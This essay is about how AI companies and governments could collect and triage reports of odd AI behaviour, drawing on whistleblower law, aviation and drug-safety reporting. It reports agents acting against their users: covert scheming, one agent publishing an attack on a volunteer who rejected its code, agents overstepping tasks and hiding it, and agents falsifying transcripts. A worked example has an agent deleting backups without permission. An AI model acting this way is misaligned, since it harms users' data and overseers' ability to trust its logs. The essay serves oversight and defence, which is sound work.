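| Law | Whom it protects from retaliation | Position of an outside researcher |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents | Can report to the state, but has no protection |
| EU AI Act, with the EU whistleblower directive | People who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors and trainees | Can complain to a national authority, but has no whistleblower protection without a work connection |
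| RAISE Act | Nobody, though New York's general labour law protects employees and many contractors | No protection |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal bill, introduced in 2025) | Would protect employees and contractors | No protection |

SB 53 also requires large developers to give the employees it covers an anonymous internal reporting channel, and forbids contracts that stop them from making protected reports. An engineer with no responsibility for safety would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of lawbreaking, and much dangerous AI behaviour breaks no law. The state rules may change, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

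Outside researchers are in the weakest position. To find a jailbreak, they usually have to ask a model for forbidden material, which breaks the company's terms of use. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that many companies promise not to pursue good-faith security researchers but exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes, so the promise may not cover jailbreak research. If California's reporting channel had existed in October 2025, Barton-Cooper could have used it to report what he found in xAI's model, but SB 53 would not have protected him if xAI had closed his account or sued him.

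Outsiders should arguably get less protection than employees. An employee can lose a salary, and a stranger who claims to be testing whether a model gives weapons advice may really want the advice. A law could deal with this by protecting only researchers who report promptly, keep dangerous details private and do not use what they find.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said a thorough investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It called their conduct a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

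The researchers disagree. According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026), Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job and said he had received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models possible to monitor. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight groups, the researchers maintained that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

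Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a real confidentiality rule while trying to make a product safer, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. An outsider would need to see the policy, what the researchers shared, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who did something similar to tell what happened. OpenAI has not published this information.

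SB 53 may do little to protect employees who talk to a private evaluator such as METR, because it covers only reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. An employee who disclosed too much to METR could therefore lose their job, even if the information concerned a serious danger.

The researchers fear that the way OpenAI talked about their dismissals has discouraged other staff from disagreeing openly about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI was in the right, because colleagues who do not know which disclosure broke the rules will tend to avoid even permitted ones. OpenAI could reduce this effect without revealing anything sensitive by telling its staff exactly what they may share with an outside investigator and whom to ask when they are unsure.

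## How labs and governments could sort odd reports

When people are free to report dangers, somebody still has to decide which reports to examine first and how thoroughly. This sorting is called triage. Aviation, drug safety and computer security have practised it for years, and aviation and drug safety have published results.

### Aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same instruction in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

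The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, asked NASA to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) because NASA neither punishes pilots nor investigates crashes. The system opened in April 1976.

Pilots have a selfish reason to report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA will not fine a pilot or suspend their licence over a violation if they report it to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been accidental and involved no crime or crash, and the pilot must have no other violation on record from the previous five years. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule.

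Two analysts, each an experienced pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic, read every report within five working days. They combine reports about the same event, call the reporter if something is unclear, remove everything that could identify anyone, and destroy the original. If they see a hazard, they alert whoever could fix it, since NASA has no power to do so.

Expert readers can recognise a problem in a report that sounds routine. A pilot once reported that an aircraft's wings had oscillated after light turbulence. Its winglets, or upturned wingtips, had been added after it was built. In its reply to the alert, the FAA said it had found "40 some similar incidents" and had begun a formal review of possible remedies (Hooey, 2021, *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*).

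By April 2026 the system had received more than 2.3 million reports and sent about 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Connell, 2016) reports that NASA sent 2,212 alerts from 2006 to 2015 and got 939 responses. In 21% of the responses the recipient had acted because of the alert, and in another 11% the recipient had started to. In 22% the recipient disputed the facts, and in 12% the recipient said there was too little information to act on. The alerts led to about 300 known actions, finished or started, or about one for every seven alerts. Some recipients may have acted without replying, and nobody can know how many crashes, if any, the alerts prevented.

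The reports are much more useful for finding hazards than for measuring them. The FAA cautions that most of them are unverified and that they should not generally be used to identify trends.

A good collection of reports is also useless if nobody has to respond to it. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had data showing repeated close encounters there and had not acted on recommendations from local controllers. Investigators counted 15,214 such encounters in just over three years. The board's chair, quoted by FlightGlobal, said the data came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA "could have used any time".

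### Drug safety

Drug regulators receive too many reports of side effects to study each one, so they use statistics to decide where to look. A common measure, the proportional reporting ratio, divides the share of reports about one drug that mention a particular problem by the same share for all other drugs.

The same calculation works for AI models. Suppose a database holds 400 reports about one model, and 12 of them mention that the model deleted something without permission. The database also holds 6,000 reports about other models, and 30 of those mention such a deletion.

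- This model: 12 / 400 = 3%
- Other models: 30 / 6,000 = 0.5%
- Ratio: 3% / 0.5% = 6

If this model were like the others, about two of its 400 reports would mention deletion. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) tested a rule that flags a problem when there are at least three reports and the lower end of the ratio's 95% confidence interval is above 1. Here the interval runs from about 3.1 to 11.6, so the rule would flag a problem.

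The flag is a reason to investigate, not proof that the model is more dangerous. The 3% is a share of reports and doesn't measure how often the model deletes files. People may give this model more access to their files than they give the others. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) warns that publicity and duplicate reports can also push numbers up. If ten of the twelve reports were copies of the other two, removing the copies would leave 2 reports out of 390, and the ratio would fall to about 1.

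A low ratio doesn't prove that a model is safe either. If 800 customers complained about a price rise, the model would have 12 deletion reports out of 1,200, and the ratio would drop to 2 even though the deletions hadn't changed. A fault that every model shared equally would produce a ratio of 1.

EMA's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) tested the method on old data for 405 important side effects that regulators eventually recognised. It flagged 217 of them (54%) an average of nearly two and a half years before other methods did. It flagged 79 later and missed 109 during the study. Staff would have had to assess about seven flags for each side effect caught early. That is a good result for the work involved, but a regulator that relied on the ratio alone would have missed more than a quarter of the side effects.

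### Software flaws

Computer security teams often have more known flaws than they can fix at once. In 2019, Carnegie Mellon University published a decision tree for choosing which to fix first, called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), and the US cybersecurity agency CISA adapted it. Analysts using CISA's version consider whether anyone is already exploiting the flaw, whether an attack could be automated, how much control an attacker would gain, how essential the affected systems are, and how badly the public could be hurt. Their answers lead to one of four decisions, ranging from monitoring the flaw to fixing it as soon as possible.

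The tree has no overall score, so two analysts who reach different decisions can find the question they disagree on. In another version, for organisations that pass reports on to software makers, analysts judge separately whether the report is credible. The guidance is to presume that it is until they find a reason to doubt it, because some wasted work is better than rejecting a sound report. That presumption wasted less work before language models could write convincing reports of flaws that don't exist.

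An AI company would have to change SSVC's first question, because an agent that deletes files on its own initiative has no attacker behind it. The company could instead ask whether the behaviour has occurred outside a test. There is less evidence that SSVC improves outcomes than that drug screening does, so SSVC is best treated as a sensible design rather than a proven one.

### The Israeli devil's advocate

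Since the 1973 war, Israel's military intelligence directorate has had a unit that argues against the directorate's assessments. Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of its research division, wrote in 2007 that the unit's officers were experienced and respected, and that their memos went directly to the director of military intelligence and the main decision-makers. Their standing and direct access should have made the unit hard to ignore.

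The unit did not prevent the surprise of October 2023. One great failure in fifty years does not show that it was useless, because it may have improved many assessments that outsiders never heard about. But there is no public count of its successes, so an AI company that copied the unit would be relying mostly on the unit's reputation.

A devil's advocate also can only reinterpret the evidence everyone else has. Intelligence officers often have no alternative, since they cannot ask an enemy to repeat an exercise. An AI company can usually run its model again, so it would probably learn more by paying testers than by paying a devil's advocate.

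### Going out to look for reports

Even people who are not afraid to report leave a lot out. Van der Schaaf and Kanse (2004), in *Checking for Biases in Incident Reporting*, studied a Dutch chemical plant where staff freely reported roughly two incidents a day. They asked 21 operators to keep private diaries of mistakes they had made and corrected. The operators recorded 33 in 15 working days, and said they would have reported only three to the plant's system. None mentioned fear or shame. They mostly thought a mistake without consequences was not worth reporting, although they judged these mistakes could have been as serious as the incidents they did report.

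One remedy is to collect evidence that people have already published for other reasons. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, did this for "scheming", which it defines as an AI system covertly pursuing goals its users or developers do not want. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for posts that mentioned AI together with scheming or a shocked reaction, and included a screenshot or a link to a conversation. They then narrowed the posts down in stages.

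| Stage | What remained |
|---|---|
| Keyword search, October 2025 to March 2026 | 3,391,950 posts |
| A cheap AI model removed posts that were clearly irrelevant, with instructions to keep anything doubtful | 183,420 |
| A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored each post from 0 to 9, and the researchers kept those with 5 or more | 895 |
| The researchers merged posts about the same event | 698 incidents |

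A score of 5 meant that the post contained clear evidence and that scheming, or something related, was a more plausible explanation than an ordinary error. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the minimum to qualify. One scored 8 and none scored 9. In the incident that scored 8, a volunteer rejected an agent's code from a widely used software library, and the agent then published a blog post attacking the volunteer.

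The researchers tested the scoring on 52 posts. Claude's scores matched the consensus of two human experts slightly more closely than the experts matched each other (0.77 against 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The test did not show how many real incidents the first, cheaper model had thrown away.

Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed the first screen rose only 1.7-fold. More discussion of the subject therefore does not explain the whole rise. But companies released several more capable agents during those months, and more people were using them. Without knowing how many conversations took place, nobody can tell whether the models had become more likely to scheme or were just doing more work. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge this, and also note that X users are disproportionately technology professionals, that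 some screenshots may be fake, and that an agent that deletes the wrong files may simply have misunderstood its instructions.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a smaller collection with better evidence for many of its cases. It has 44 incidents in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions: 18 from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and 2 that companies shared anonymously. METR gives separate grades for how far the agent overstepped its task and how much it did to hide this. The agent did some of both in 25 incidents. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident. METR says it cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 falsified parts of some transcripts, so logs may not always be reliable.

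Both collections depend on someone recognising strange behaviour after the fact. In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published a framework of indicators, a tool intelligence services have long used. Analysts list in advance the signs that would suggest a danger is developing, then watch for them. Having a sign on the list makes it harder to explain away when it appears. But a list covers only dangers somebody has thought of, so it cannot replace a channel for reports that fit no category.

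### A procedure in eight steps

These systems and the earlier cases suggest a procedure for AI companies. Good evidence supports some of the steps, while others are inferences from past failures.

| Step | Basis | How strong is it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accept reports of any odd behaviour from anyone | ASRS | Evidence from aviation |
| 2. Read each report first without the sender's name | Experiments on peer review | Evidence, but from a different task |
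| 3. Score severity and credibility separately | SSVC | Mostly inference |
| 4. Run the cheapest test that could settle the matter | The Therac-25 and the stones at L'Aigle | Case histories |
| 5. Search a log for similar reports and join them | ASRS and drug screening | Evidence from both |
| 6. Answer by a deadline | Reagan National and the unanswered email to xAI | Inference from failures |
| 7. Allow an appeal to someone outside the product team | Thiokol and NASA before Challenger's launch | Inference from failures |
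| 8. Audit a random sample of rejected reports | Arithmetic | Inference |

Nobody has tested the eight steps together. ASRS is not evidence for the second step, because its analysts can see who sent a report and sometimes call the sender.

### One report from start to finish

Suppose a village council clerk uses an AI company's agent to manage the council's files. The clerk writes to the company through its ordinary help form, saying that the agent has twice deleted the backups just after the clerk mentioned going on holiday, and that it seems to be jealous.

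**Intake.** The help desk would normally answer this message with advice on restoring files. Under the procedure, staff forward any message reporting that the AI did something nobody asked for, whatever the sender thinks the reason was.

**First reading.** A reader sees the message without the clerk's name, job or employer. The reader ignores the jealousy and writes down the checkable claim that the agent twice deleted backups without permission after the user mentioned going away. Spelling and tone still give the reader some idea of who is writing.

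**Two scores.** The reader gives the report 3 out of 4 for severity, because many customers could lose data, and 2 out of 4 for credibility, because it is specific but has no evidence attached. A single score would lose this distinction. On the scale Shaffer Shane and colleagues used for scheming, for example, a 5 can mean good evidence of something minor or weaker evidence of something worse. The reader sees who sent the report, and whether that person has sent others, only after scoring it. This information may justify changing the credibility score.

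The quickest test is for an engineer to look up the company's record of the two sessions, with the clerk's permission. This takes twenty minutes, which the earlier rule for when to check easily justifies. The record shows that both sessions contain a command that deleted the backups, but it doesn't show why.

**Log.** A search finds 11 other reports of unauthorised deletion by the same model, which with the clerk's make up the 12 in the earlier calculation. One is a copy of another, which reduces the ratio from 6 to 5.5. In seven of the others, the user had also just said they were about to leave. To test whether this matters, the engineer runs the same task 40 times on a dummy folder, mentioning a holiday in half of the runs. The agent deletes the backups in 6 of the 20 runs that mention a holiday and in none of the rest. If mentioning the holiday made no difference, the chance of all six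 deletions falling in that half would be about 1 in 100.

The agent's records suggest that it cleared disk space before times when it expected nobody to be around to answer questions, so that its work would not stall. The clerk was right to connect the behavior with the holidays, but wrong to explain it as jealousy.

**Deadline.** Within five working days, the time ASRS allows for its first reading, the company tells the clerk what it found and when it expects to have a fix. If it needs longer to investigate, it must say so by then.

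**Appeal.** The product team might have replied that the agent was working as intended because the clerk had given it permission to manage files. The clerk could then ask for a second opinion from someone who does not report to the product's manager and whose bonus does not depend on the product's release date.

If the first reader had rejected the message as a joke, the company could then have caught it only through a random check of rejected reports.

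### What a second check does

In the earlier example of an office that gets 10,000 reports a month, the normal screen passed 4.5 real reports and about 500 false ones. Suppose a second, equally accurate check examines everything that passed.

| | Real reports | False reports | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first check | 4.5 | 500 | 0.9% |
| After the second check | about 4 | 25 | 14% |

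An engineer who investigates the remaining reports will find a real danger in about one in seven, instead of one in 110, which is often enough that people can stay interested in the work.

This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. Suppose half of the false reports that fooled the first reader would fool the second for the same reason, perhaps because both readers are copies of the same AI model. About 260 false reports would then get through instead of 25. The second check should therefore use a different kind of evidence, such as session records, rather than a second opinion on the same text.

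The second check also rejects some real reports, so the office would now miss about 11 a year instead of 6. An audit could find some of them, and would find more by looking at reports rejected at the second check. If auditors re-examined 100 of those each month, they would find about one real report a year. If they took the 100 from reports rejected at the first check, they would find about one every 16 years.

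Sampling a few reports from the first pile is still worthwhile, because all these figures assume the office knows how many reports are real. If 1% of the reports in that pile were real, a sample of 100 would have a 63% chance of including at least one, which would show the office that its screen was much worse than it thought.

### Who should do what

The company has to do most of the testing, because it has the session records and can change the model. It should run the first six steps itself and hear the first appeal.

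A company cannot easily compare its products with those of other companies. The 6,000 reports in the deletion example concerned other models, and no developer would have them all. An independent clearing house could collect reports from several companies and from the public, perhaps through a form such as FLARE-AI, remove duplicates, calculate the ratios and warn every developer whose model might share a fault. Like NASA, it should have no power to punish anyone. It could also hear appeals that a company had refused and carry out the audits, since a company that audits itself has a reason not to look hard for faults.

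Governments would have three jobs that neither of the others can do. They can protect people who report, as the FAA does with pilots. They can require a company to answer an alert by a fixed date, which NASA cannot do. They can also take over urgent or criminal cases, such as an AI agent attacking a hospital. ASRS already forwards reports of crimes and accidents to other agencies instead of processing them.

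The government would need a deadline too. At Reagan National, the organisation that failed to act on the data was the regulator.

### Objections

**The office could receive more reports than it can handle.** ASRS handles about 10,000 reports a month. *Motivations for Incident Reporting*, a guide to such systems, cites an older estimate that each one cost about $100 to analyse. At that rate, the office in the example would spend $12 million a year, which a large AI company could afford. But ASRS reports come mainly from trained professionals, while anyone with a chatbot can produce a thousand plausible reports in an afternoon. An AI model can do the first screening, as in the study of posts on X, and the form can ask for something that real users can easily supply but others would find hard to invent, such as the session identifier. The office should put reports without it lower in the queue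 rather than discard them.

**A rival could fake a danger** by sending twelve invented reports, which would be enough to produce the ratio of 6. The damage would be small if a high ratio led only to a private investigation, and much larger if the clearing house published every flag immediately. The clearing house should count only reports whose sessions the developer can confirm, and ask someone independent to check when a developer denies that an embarrassing session took place. The first reader does not see the sender's name, so another member of staff has to check for conflicts of interest afterwards.

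**The log would collect dangerous methods in one place.** This is a serious problem for jailbreaks that produce help with weapons. The searchable log could contain only the model, the type of behaviour and its severity, with the prompts and answers in a separate store that very few people can open. ASRS destroys its original reports, which protects reporters well but means that nobody can return to them when a new pattern emerges. For AI, keeping the originals under tight control is probably better, because a later model or a better test may show what an old report meant.

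**Written warnings would be used in court.** *Motivations for Incident Reporting* notes the fear that a company could face punitive damages if it recorded an incident and failed to act before an accident with the same cause. Aviation law addresses part of this problem. The FAA may not use ASRS reports to punish the people who send them, and Ryan (2026), in *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*, describes an order from that October protecting certain safety information that industry groups share voluntarily. A similar law for AI could stop regulators from penalising a company merely for passing a report to the clearing house. It should not keep the underlying facts out of court. Otherwise, a company could make any embarrassing discovery unusable by reporting it, and people like the sub-postmasters would find it even harder to prove what the company had known.

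**Some real faults will not recur when the company tests for them.** AI models can respond differently to the same input, so failing to reproduce a fault may be as weak evidence against it as it was with the Therac-25. If an agent misbehaves in 10% of runs, there is a 12% chance that 20 test runs will all be clean. Even 300 clean runs are consistent with a fault that appears in up to about 1% of runs. At a 1% rate, a product with a million sessions a day would misbehave 10,000 times a day. The company should record how many times it tried to reproduce the fault and under what conditions, and mark the report "not reproduced" instead of "false".

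Session records also help here, because they can show that something happened even if nobody can reproduce it. The company must keep them long enough for late complaints to arrive, which conflicts with customers' interest in having private conversations deleted. One compromise is to delete records on schedule but preserve any session a report refers to as soon as the report arrives.
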